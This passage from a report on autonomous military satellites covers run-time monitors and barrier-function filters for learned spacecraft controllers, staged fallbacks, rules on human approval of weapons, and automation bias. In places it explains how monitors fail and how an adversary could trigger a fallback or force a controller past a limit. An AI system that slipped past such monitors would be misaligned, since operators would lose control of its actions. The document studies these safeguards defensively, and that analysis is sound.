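Most safety filters assume the state is known perfectly, according to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), which describes two kinds of fix. One adds a safety margin to the limit at the estimated position, and the other looks for a command that would be safe at every position the vehicle might be in. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of drones with poor satellite navigation, also considers giving the learned controller the worst-case position instead of correcting its command afterwards.

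In the illustration, a designer who allowed for a 10-metre error would set a speed limit of 0.89 metres per second at an estimated distance of 50 metres. The satellite would also have to stop at an estimated 10 metres, even if its estimate were perfect. The allowance works only if the real error stays below 10 metres, and the slow drift in false navigation signals described earlier could push the error past that while still passing the sensor consistency test.

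Even a perfectly verified monitor can fail if it uses the same navigation data as the main controller, as DART's collision-avoidance function did. The monitor therefore needs independent sensing, which DART's investigators recommended.

### Docking, turning and inspection in simulation

Dunlap and colleagues, whose work the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped fund, simulated a 12-kilogram spacecraft docking with another from 9.85 kilometres away. It could travel at no more than 10 metres per second along each axis, and had to slow down as it approached, to at most 0.2 at contact. The main controller, a conventional program rather than a learned one, did not account for these limits, and without a monitor the spacecraft exceeded them.

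The researchers tested switching and barrier functions, each in two versions. One version used a precomputed formula for the safe region. The other predicted the path the spacecraft would take under the backup controller and checked whether it was safe. All four methods kept the spacecraft within its limits in the simulation shown for each. Switching based on predicted paths caused "chattering", rapid jumps between the main controller and the backup.

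The methods differed more in computing time, averaged over 100 simulations. With a formula, the barrier function took 3.25 times as long as switching. With predicted paths, switching took about 11 times as long as the fastest method and the barrier function about 13 times. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching when processing power is scarce, and barrier functions for operational use when the computer can handle them.

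Their predictions covered only 5 seconds, which suited limits on speed. In the braking illustration, stopping from 1 metre per second takes 100 seconds, so a monitor that checked only position over the next 5 seconds would intervene far too late. A longer prediction gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computing.

Later work with AFRL connections extended the method to inspection. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Carer and Abdin, 2026) summarises several of these studies. One used barrier functions to filter the commands of a learned inspection controller, and another enforced limits on position, speed, orientation, temperature and power at the same time. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) compares central monitoring of several inspecting spacecraft with separate monitors on each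 one. An AFRL programme on trusted autonomy also supported *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024), which applies the method to turning a spacecraft.

Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, translated the European Space Agency's guidelines for close approaches into barrier functions. In their simulations, a robotic spacecraft captured a tumbling target while filters enforced a cone-shaped approach corridor, kept the target in view and stopped the robot arm from hitting the spacecraft.

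In a University of Würzburg study, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) measured what a monitor adds to a learned controller. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to train a controller to turn a simulated spacecraft without pointing its telescope into a forbidden cone, such as the area around the Sun. During training, the controller lost reward for pointing the telescope near or inside the cone.

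The researchers ran 10,000 simulated turns with the reward alone, then repeated the test with a barrier-function filter at two settings.

| | Reward alone | With filter | With over-cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that entered the forbidden cone | 2.66 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Turns that did not settle on the target | 0.32 percent | 0.22 percent | 0.70 percent |
| Average time to settle | 27.8 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 37.2 seconds |

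The penalty trained the controller to avoid the cone most of the time, but it still failed to do so about 266 times. The filter prevented these failures and added less than a second to the average turn. A filter can keep a poor controller out of danger without improving its performance. Some turns still did not settle, and Yang and Ben-Larbi found that the learned controller had caused them.

Zero failures in 10,000 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This bound applies only to conditions like those in the simulation, which had one forbidden cone and no outside disturbances. The simulation therefore did not test the filter against the kind of orientation error that destroyed Hitomi.

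Some researchers want to build the limits into training instead of using a monitor. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCoCaT* that barrier functions and run-time monitors need too much computing for small spacecraft. They also found that training can make a controller too cautious to be useful. In their simulated docking trials with a small satellite, an existing method obeyed the limits 97.1 percent of the time but never completed a docking, because hovering outside the docking corridor earned more reward than entering it. After they added a separate signal for success, the controller completed 79.4 percent of its attempts and obeyed the limits 94.5 percent of the time, which still leaves many violations for a monitor to prevent.

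### Letting designers set the risk

Carer and Abdin argue that the monitors in earlier inspection studies guarantee safety under an assumed model but don't let a designer specify how much risk to accept. In their own method, the designer first sets a limit on violations. During training, the penalty for entering a keep-out sphere rises when violations exceed that limit and can fall again when they stay below it.

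In one simulation, a spacecraft inspected a satellite like those in Europe's Galileo navigation system. The satellite was 13 metres across and surrounded by a keep-out sphere with a radius of 30 metres. The spacecraft chose among 100 camera positions, each 50 metres from the sphere's centre. Its typical errors were half a metre in position, 5 millimetres per second in speed and 2 percent in each thruster firing.

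The tolerated risk applies to each transfer between camera positions, but one inspection takes 20 to 30 transfers. The last column in the table gives an illustrative estimate of the chance of entering the sphere at least once during an inspection, assuming independent transfers and an average number of them.

| Tolerated risk per transfer | Measured rate per transfer | Average transfers | Chance per inspection |
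|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.52 percent | 23 | 11 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.47 percent | 25 | 11 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.90 percent | 28 | 41 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.30 percent | 32 | 66 percent |
| 20 percent | 13.28 percent | 32 | 99 percent |
| None set: fixed 5-metre margin | 1.14 percent | 19 | 20 percent |

The measured rate stayed below the tolerated rate in every case. But a commander who approved "2 percent" as the risk of an inspection would be accepting roughly 11 percent. Another country might treat entry into the sphere as a hostile approach, even though the sphere is much larger than the satellite and entering it does not necessarily mean a collision.

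Carer and Abdin report that their learned controller, set to 2 percent, had less than half the per-transfer violation rate of planning with a fixed margin. The advantage was smaller over a whole inspection, about 11 percent against 20 percent for the fixed margin, because the learned controller made more transfers. It also used about a quarter more fuel. They tested only one fixed margin, and a wider one might have done better.

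A tolerated risk is a target for the average, and this method does not block an individual transfer that is likely to enter the sphere. If the real navigation errors were larger than the simulated ones, the average could also exceed the target. A designer could use the method to plan the inspection and have a separate monitor check each command.

### What learned controllers have done in orbit

The operators' own reports describe two successful tests in 2025, both with controllers trained in simulation. On 27 May, the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot, inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) believe this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International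 Space Station Astrobee Testing*). During training, they varied the robot's goals and mass distribution so that the controller would cope with differences between the simulation and the real robot.

On 30 October, a neural network rotated InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. An earlier project had planned to try one on a European satellite, but AI had full control only in simulation and ground tests. InnoCube's network brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the test.

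InnoCube's engineers put the network inside what they call a Safety Cage. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the software would immediately switch off the AI and put the satellite in a safe idle state. They also capped the reaction wheels at 1,000 revolutions per minute on two axes and 500 on the third, although training had allowed more than 16,000. They later relaxed some limits. No experiment could last more than 15 minutes.

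These checks ran as a separate module in control software on a 40-megahertz processor, so simple limits are practical even on very small satellites. This does not show that the heavier calculations that worry Arora and colleagues would be practical too. If the monitor runs on the same processor as the AI, one hardware fault could stop both, which is a common-cause failure.

The 1-degree accuracy shows that the network could steer InnoCube to match the satellite's own state estimate, but not that the satellite pointed at the right place in the sky. InnoCube has no star tracker, and the experiment calculated orientation by adding up gyroscope readings from an arbitrary starting point. That was enough to test the controller, but a missile-warning telescope would also need an accurate estimate of its orientation.

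Neither test involved approaching another satellite or responding to an adversary. For those tasks, the evidence for learned control still comes from simulations and ground tests.

### Levels of autonomy and stages of fallback

European space projects have a common scale for how much a spacecraft does without control from the ground. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization defines four levels of mission execution in its operability standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11. The examples in the table are invented.

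| Level | What the spacecraft does | Example for the patrol satellite |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows commands from the ground, with limited onboard functions for safety | Operators command each thruster firing |
| E2 | Carries out a stored plan that the ground prepared | It flies an approach that operators uploaded the day before |
| E3 | Adapts its operations to events on board | It turns its telescope when a new object appears |
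| E4 | Receives goals and plans how to meet them | Operators tell it to inspect an object, and it plans the approach |

The levels describe how much planning happens on board, not whether the software uses AI. InnoCube's network controlled the wheels directly, but operators commanded the first manoeuvres live and later sent lists of commands, which corresponds roughly to E1 and E2. At E4, ground staff may not see a plan before the spacecraft carries it out, so a monitor becomes more important. But the monitor checks only motion, so it would not detect a patrol satellite that obeyed every speed and distance limit while inspecting the wrong object.

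The standard has a separate scale for handling failures. At level F1, the spacecraft isolates the fault and puts itself in a safe state until ground controllers can help. At F2, it restores normal operations itself.

Safe mode is the usual last resort, in which the spacecraft maintains power, attitude and communications and stops its other work. Dunlap and colleagues recommend reaching it in stages, which they call Plans A to D. The table gives their plans for docking and an invented equivalent for the early-warning satellite.

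| Stage | Docking spacecraft | Early-warning satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The main controller flies the approach | AI plans manoeuvres and controls pointing |
| Plan B | The monitor corrects unsafe commands and gives control back as soon as it can | The same |
| Plan C | A backup controller moves the spacecraft to a parking orbit and keeps control until a set condition is met | A conventional controller keeps the sensor pointed at the Earth until staff restore the AI |
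| Plan D | The spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth | Safe mode, which stops missile warning |

The spacecraft moves to Plan C if Plan B is not enough, if a fault undermines the monitor, or if an operator wants to pause and investigate. Keeping the backup in control for longer also prevents the rapid switching that occurred in the docking simulation.

### When the fallback is dangerous

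One objection to this approach is that it is not always safe for a spacecraft to stop acting. If the patrol satellite in the braking illustration shut off its thrusters 50 metres from the boundary while closing at 1 metre per second, it would cross the boundary in 50 seconds, because it needs its thrusters to brake.

Even a complete stop doesn't last, because two spacecraft at slightly different heights orbit at different speeds. Suppose the patrol satellite stops 100 metres ahead of another satellite in low orbit and 5 metres above it, then turns off its thrusters. By the standard equations for relative motion, it would rise and drift back towards the other satellite, passing roughly 35 metres away about 50 minutes later. If the keep-out boundary were 50 metres from the other satellite, the patrol satellite would cross it despite having stopped well outside.

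The monitor and the fallback can also contain mistakes. In December 1998, NASA's NEAR spacecraft fired its main engine to slow down for arrival at the asteroid Eros. The normal jolt of ignition exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low, so the software aborted the burn. The commands for handling an abort were incomplete, and the spacecraft began to tumble. Controllers lost contact for 27 hours, and NEAR used 29 kilograms of fuel before it settled into safe mode. It entered orbit around Eros more than a year late. The Hitomi spacecraft was lost after its safe mode made it spin faster.

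An adversary might trigger the fallback on purpose. It could dazzle a sensor, send false navigation signals or fly just close enough to break a distance limit. If the early-warning satellite responded by entering safe mode, the adversary would have interrupted missile warning at a time of its choosing, without damaging anything. If each recovery took 12 hours and the adversary triggered safe mode twice a week, the satellite would be out of service 14 percent of the time.

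A hostile spacecraft could also manoeuvre so that no available command satisfies every limit on what the AI's spacecraft may do. Sportelli, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, tested a controller in a competition based on the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, where their spacecraft had to reach a target while a hostile guard tried to interfere. The AI adjusted the settings of a conventional controller, such as how strongly to avoid the guard, but did not command the thrusters itself. The design won the competition.

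When that controller can't find a path that stays outside the keep-out zone around the guard, it may relax that limit and add a large penalty to its calculation. This is sensible, since having no command at all could be worse. But an opponent can sometimes use this to force the spacecraft past a limit that its owners thought was firm. Designers need to decide in advance which limits the controller may relax, and in what order.

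### Safer fallbacks

Engineers can address these objections by planning an approach so that the spacecraft would miss the other satellite if its thrusters failed at any point. They call such a path passively safe. It usually takes longer than flying straight at the target, as DART did, but the spacecraft doesn't need a working computer to avoid a collision.

The docking study applies the same idea to its fallback, the parking orbits. At the right relative speed, a spacecraft traces an ellipse around the other satellite without using fuel. At the study's orbital height, a spacecraft 100 metres directly above the other satellite would need to move backwards relative to it at about 0.2 metres per second. In the simplified equations, it would then stay on this ellipse indefinitely and never come closer than 100 metres.

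Real parking orbits drift, and the speed error of 5 millimetres per second that Carer and Abdin assumed could shift the ellipse forwards or backwards by about 90 metres on each orbit. That is nearly the spacecraft's minimum distance from the other satellite. Designers can reduce the danger by adding a sideways motion, timed so that the spacecraft circles the other satellite's line of flight instead of crossing it, so drifting along that line doesn't cause a collision. The spacecraft still needs to correct its path eventually, and staying in a parking orbit around another country's satellite may look more threatening than leaving.

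Fallbacks should also preserve the service that matters most. If the early-warning satellite's AI proposed a bad manoeuvre, under Plan C in the table the satellite would lose the AI but keep its sensor pointed at the Earth, so it could continue watching for missiles. An adversary who provoked that response would gain much less than one who forced the satellite into safe mode.

The evidence required can differ for each stage, just as the thresholds for manoeuvres and weapons depend on their consequences. Correcting one command does little harm, so the monitor can do it after a single reading. The satellite could require confirmation from a different sensor before it interrupts its mission to enter safe mode. That would make a false trigger harder to create, but waiting would be a mistake when the battery is nearly empty. The designer might therefore let low power trigger safe mode immediately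 and require more evidence for a suspected navigation fault.

Designers need to plan recovery from a fallback as carefully as the fallback itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Infrastructure in Space* that interruptions to prevent overheating made a long-running AI task on a satellite hard to resume, because the software had to restore its earlier state. A navigation program's saved estimate of the spacecraft's state may also be out of date when the program restarts, so it should take new measurements before it regains control of the thrusters.

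Automatic recovery at level F2 would shorten each outage, but it could return control to a faulty or compromised AI. The satellite could instead restore only its sensor and communications by itself, leaving the AI off until staff have examined the cause. If the same trigger occurs several times, staff should consider whether someone is causing it.

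## Deciding which actions need human approval

A monitor can stop a spacecraft from flying dangerously, but it can't determine whether the spacecraft should be inspecting, jamming or attacking an object at all. Commanders have to decide which of these actions the software may start alone. They can let it act and report afterwards, have it announce an action and proceed unless someone vetoes it in time, or require it to wait for a person's approval.

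A veto and prior approval both involve a person, but they differ when the operator doesn't respond. Under a veto, the software acts anyway, so an operator who is overloaded or cut off by jamming has in effect approved an action without knowing about it. Under prior approval, the software waits. The choice between them depends on whether it would be worse to act without a human decision or to fail to act.

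### Sorting the actions

Designers can sort actions by whether they can be undone, how they affect others, how likely they are to start or widen a conflict, and how much time there is to decide. Time should be considered last, because otherwise software would make the most dangerous decisions when threats develop fastest.

One workable rule is to require prior approval for any action that is irreversible or likely to escalate a conflict, however little time there is. Actions that are easy to undo and hardly affect anyone else can be automatic. For everything in between, the software should request approval if there is time to get it, and otherwise act subject to a veto. The table applies this rule to the invented early-warning satellite.

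| Action | Can it be undone? | Effect on others | Risk of escalation | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point another sensor at the object | Yes, within minutes | Other users lose that sensor for a while | Low | Automatic, except for sensors that missile warning needs |
| Small evasive manoeuvre | Mostly, at the cost of fuel | Slight, if the new path is clear | Low | Automatic, within a fuel limit |
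| Large evasive manoeuvre | Mostly, but the lost hours of warning are gone | Commanders lose missile warning | Moderate | Approval if there is time, otherwise a veto |
| Jam the object | The signal stops, but the consequences may not | Civilians may use the same satellite | High | Prior approval |
| Destroy the object | No | Debris threatens every satellite nearby | Very high | Prior approval |

Even the mildest action needs human approval in some cases. If the software redirects a radar that would otherwise confirm missile launches, the warning system temporarily loses one of the two independent types of sensor that dual phenomenology requires.

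If weapons require prior human approval, the operators could lose their satellite when a threat arrives before the request is answered. Under the rule, that loss is acceptable because the satellite can usually try to escape by moving. A city under missile attack cannot move, so the same reasoning would justify more automation for an interceptor aimed at an incoming warhead.

### American rules on weapons

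The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

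Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That statement describes the department's practice, which the department could change without amending the directive. The same article describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not publicly released, that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them, which in this report's terms gives people at most a veto.

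The directive's strongest safeguard is a review by three senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including those that defend crewed bases, vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they attack only equipment and an operator supervises them. Missile defence seems to need this kind of exception for time pressure, but the exemption applies to local defence, so it probably would not cover interceptors in orbit that protected a whole country.

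Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed "vehicles and/or vessels". It is unclear whether the directive counts satellites as vehicles. If it does, an armed satellite could guard another satellite without a senior review.

Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. Jamming a satellite seems to fit that description, although the directive does not mention jamming. The human-judgement requirement would still apply. However, the directive sorts weapons largely by the physical harm they do, while the main danger of jamming a military satellite is how its owner might respond.

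The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not apply to sensor retasking or evasive manoeuvres by an unarmed satellite. It also does not apply to an unarmed patrol satellite that autonomously flies close to a rival's nuclear command satellite, even though the rival might take the approach for the start of an attack.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders can't easily tell how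 the reviews work in practice.

The directive is also due for an update, which President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due by 3 September, with yearly reviews to follow, but no revised version appears to be public as of early October. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A veto, or even a shutdown after a mistake, could meet that definition.

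Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what would offset the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

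A Senate committee has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules are not yet law. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress is still urging Congress to include safeguards in the defence act for 2027.

### Nuclear decisions and the positions of other states

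The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision is a statement of policy and does not list banned systems or set a penalty.

The Biden administration went further in its written policy. In its 2022 nuclear review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, and in a 2024 framework it prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which Trump's memorandum rescinds along with "associated guidance", so the prohibition has apparently lapsed. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may.

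The word "informing" matters for missile warning because a president who makes the final decision in person may still rely on a warning that software detected, classified and summarised. The 2025 act concerns how a decision is carried out, so it does little to limit AI at that earlier stage.

A growing number of states want lethal autonomous weapons to be regulated internationally or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). China has supported a ban in principle but defines the weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it proposed prohibiting weapons that are lethal, act with no human control at any point in their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover a weapon that a person could switch off or one that only disabled satellites.

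Britain promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy that political leaders would keep control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. The same year, Britain, France and the United States jointly pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons.

| Text | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the US Defense Department, which can waive or replace parts of it | Unarmed spacecraft, cyber capabilities, warning software |
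| US defence act for 2025 | Enacted statement of policy | AI that supplies the evidence for a nuclear decision |
| British, French and American pledge, 2022 | Declaration | How much involvement is enough |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Declaration | AI in warning and in conventional attacks |
| Chinese paper, 2022 | Negotiating position | Non-lethal attacks and weapons that a person can stop |

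The law of war binds all of these states, however autonomous their weapons are. It limits what they may attack and how, but it doesn't specify which of a satellite's actions need human approval.

### Decisions that look like settings

Some automated decisions aren't covered by the rules on weapons because they don't involve a weapon. *Decisions without deciders*, published in The Space Review in August 2026, makes this argument about allocation, the choice of who gets scarce bandwidth, satellite images or sensor time. In a crisis, configuration settings determine, for example, which users a network slows down first or which images a company releases. Software applies these settings in milliseconds, under rules somebody wrote months earlier.

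A commercial satellite operator can therefore determine which military unit stays connected just by exercising its contractual rights. Because there are too many of these choices to involve a person in each one, the article recommends contracts that set priorities for satellite services in peacetime, much as American telephone networks already prioritize emergency calls by officials. It also recommends naming an official who can override an allocation and is accountable for it, and requiring the software to log each decision.

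The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which supports the claim about bandwidth and images. It is less clear whether it covers software that recommends which weapon to use against which target. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying potential targets and prioritising selected ones, so it probably covers a tool built into a weapon system. It might not cover a separate planning tool that sends its recommendation to the weapon's crew. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, would close this gap by treating the whole chain from sensor data to attack as a weapon system.

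Trump's memorandum deals with part of the commercial problem. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A company that kept the AI running but gave another customer's data priority might still comply.

Allocation also affects the other defences. Suppose two satellites report approaching objects and only one radar is free. The software that assigns the radar determines which report gets cross-domain verification. The other report may stay below every threshold for action because nobody checked it. No approval rule would apply to the software's choice, because it only changed a schedule.

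### Does distance make approval impossible?

Another argument is that the laws of physics rule out human approval in space. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, published in June 2026, describes a hypothetical early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has seconds to evade an approaching object. It argues that a "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and the ground makes real-time human control physically impossible.

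A radio signal travels at roughly 300,000 kilometres a second, so it takes about 0.24 seconds to cover the 36,000 kilometres to geostationary orbit and back. The table compares this delay with invented but plausible times for the other steps.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Data travel from the satellite to the ground | 0.12 seconds |
| Software processes the data and raises an alert | 30 seconds |
| An analyst checks the alert | 5 minutes |
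| A radar looks for the object | 10 minutes |
| A commander approves a response | 5 minutes |
| Operators prepare and check the command | 2 minutes |
| The command travels to the satellite | 0.12 seconds |

The total is about 22 and a half minutes, and the signal accounts for less than 0.02 percent of it. Commanders could shorten nearly all of the rest by keeping analysts on duty, preparing commands in advance or letting a more junior officer approve them.

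The scenario also assumes an unusually late warning. An object closing at 10 metres per second from 100 kilometres away takes almost three hours to arrive. The satellite would have only five seconds to respond if nobody noticed the object until it was 50 metres away. In that case, better surveillance would help more than faster approval.

A satellite in low orbit may be within range of a particular ground station for only ten minutes of each roughly 95-minute orbit, so a request for approval sent at the wrong moment could go unanswered for more than an hour. More ground stations or relay satellites can shorten the delay, but an adversary can still cause one by jamming the link. Some attacks, such as shining a laser into a telescope, give no warning, so any protective shutter has to close automatically.

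The June article's case is stronger where it discusses jamming. When the link is down, the satellite either acts on authority it received earlier or does nothing. The article calls for the Space Force to write into its doctrine which decisions a machine may make in which circumstances, build those limits into the hardware, and keep a secure record of every autonomous decision for commanders to review once contact returns.

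A commander can delegate authority in advance by approving a class of actions under stated conditions. This is reasonable for the small manoeuvre in the first table, where a mistake wastes some fuel. It is much harder to defend for weapons, because the commander would be approving an attack on an object that nobody had yet seen, and a later review might establish who was responsible but could not undo the attack.

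Designers also need to decide what a satellite may do on its own when it loses contact. If losing the link allowed it to jam or shoot, an adversary could jam the link and then provoke it into attacking. But an adversary could also leave the satellite helpless by jamming the link if that took away all of its authority. A safer design keeps the satellite's permission to move and doesn't add any others.

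### Is a person an independent check?

Human approval can work like a second channel only if the person can detect errors that the software misses. Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers who explained the 1983 Soviet alarm, doubts that people do this reliably. He cites the false American missile alerts of June 1980, when duty officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though their direct sensor data showed no attack.

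Podvig finds the second alert, on 6 June, more troubling because Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers again, even though the same fault had caused a false alarm three days earlier. According to one declassified account, the command took another 13 minutes to end its own alert after the conference evaluating the data had closed.

Podvig blames the assumptions behind the procedures more than the officers. If planners assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption shapes both the checklists and the judgement that people are supposed to exercise independently of them. He worries that a polished assessment written by AI would be harder to dismiss than a row of random numbers, particularly if the staff at headquarters couldn't explain it either.

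The same events can also be read more favorably, since officers did conclude that both alarms were false, and starting a bomber's engines is reversible. But the people involved could have rejected the warning sooner with the data they had, and a system that gave them only two minutes to veto would have acted before the alert ended.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how much people defer to automated advice. They gave students a simulated flying task and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students using it followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them showing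 it was wrong.

Experts are better than novices at resisting wrong AI suggestions, but not by enough to rely on them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

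Neither experiment involved missile-warning staff, so the percentages are only a guide. If software recommended a wrong action 10 times in 1,000, a reviewer who caught 90 percent of these errors would let one through. A reviewer who accepted 65 percent of them, like Skitka's students, would let through 6.5. That review would make the system only about one and a half times as reliable, rather than ten times. Adding a second reviewer at the same screen may not help much, because a misleading screen is what engineers call a common-cause failure and can mislead both people. In later experiments by Skitka's group, pairs made these errors about as often as individuals.

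A similar pattern appeared in the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The system had mistaken the British jet for a missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

### Making approval worth having

Direct access to the sensor data helps reviewers, but it isn't enough. The officers of 1980 had this access and still sounded the alarm, so the procedure should require reviewers to look at the data before they approve anything. Podvig suggests a checklist might also have included an entry for an operator who doesn't trust the display.

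Having people form an opinion before they see the AI's answer also helps. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before the AI's suggestion appeared. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Skitka's group found that people also made fewer errors when they expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Both remedies take time, so they are better suited to responding to a slow approach in geosynchronous orbit than to a missile a few minutes from impact.

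Commanders tend to loosen such safeguards under pressure. The 2011 warning instruction that Hayes analysed requires two separate actions to release a theatre missile report in peacetime, but lets the site commander allow a single action in a crisis or war.

Skipping the second button press during a large attack saves an operator only about a second per report. That may matter when there are dozens of reports to release, and theatre commanders accept false alarms in exchange for speed. But people are most likely to believe an accidental report in a crisis. Anyone who writes approval rules for a satellite should decide in peacetime which steps a commander may drop, and those steps should not include the approvals for jamming and weapons.

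## Testing whether the defences work together

A second sensor, a human reviewer and a confidence threshold can each pass a separate test and still fail together. A designer who tests them one at a time will probably multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they all fail, which is correct only if their errors are independent. The early-warning satellite example, whose figures are all invented, shows how wrong that estimate can be.

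### The running case from alert to action

Suppose other objects make 10,000 harmless approaches to the satellite, and the model calls 100 of them hostile. In separate tests, the second sensor wrongly confirmed 2 percent of false alarms, and a reviewer with separate data caught 90 percent of those the sensor confirmed. The designer multiplies these results and expects 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 false alarms to remain.

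But 20 of the 100 false alarms come from an error in the object catalogue, which the second sensor also uses. The sensor confirms all 20, along with 2 percent of the other 80, so about 22 remain. The reviewer with separate data rejects all but about 2, which is still eleven times as many as the designer expected. A reviewer who has only the fused display, which contains the same catalogue error, might catch 30 percent and leave about 15.

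The table starts from the reviewer with the fused display and shows what several improvements would do.

| Change | False alarms left |
|---|---|
| None | 15.1 |
| Halve the model's other false alarms, from 80 to 40 | 14.6 |
| Halve the second sensor's error rate, from 2 to 1 percent | 14.6 |
| Repair the catalogue, so that it causes 2 false alarms instead of 20 | 2.5 |
| Give the reviewer separate data | 2.2 |
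| Repair the catalogue and give the reviewer separate data | 0.4 |

Halving one component's error rate removes only about half a false alarm here, although it would look impressive in a test of that component alone. Either repairing the catalogue or giving the reviewer separate data removes about 13 false alarms. The reviewer must also catch 90 percent of catalogue errors. A reviewer who caught 90 percent of other errors but no catalogue errors would leave about 20 false alarms.

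Each check also rejects some real threats. Suppose there are 10 hostile approaches as well as the 10,000 harmless ones. The model detects 95 percent of them, the second sensor confirms 90 percent of those, and either reviewer approves 95 percent of what the sensor confirms. The last two columns below use the penalties from the earlier table of actions, which are 1 for a needless small manoeuvre and 50 for a missed threat when the action is a manoeuvre, and 200 for wrongful jamming and 20 for a missed threat when the action is jamming.

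| Checks before acting | Wrong actions | Missed threats | Total cost, small manoeuvre | Total cost, jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 10 | 500 | 200 |
| Model alone | 100 | 0.5 | 125 | 20,010 |
| Model and second sensor | 21.6 | 1.5 | 94 | 4,349 |
| Both, and a reviewer with the fused display | 15.1 | 1.9 | 109 | 3,062 |
| Both, and a reviewer with separate data | 2.2 | 1.9 | 96 | 470 |
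| The same, with the catalogue repaired | 0.4 | 1.9 | 94 | 110 |

For a small manoeuvre, the second sensor is worth having but the reviewer is not. Even with separate data, the reviewer prevents about 19 minor mistakes but adds 0.4 missed threats, which raises the total cost slightly. With a repaired catalogue and no reviewer, the total cost would fall to about 76.

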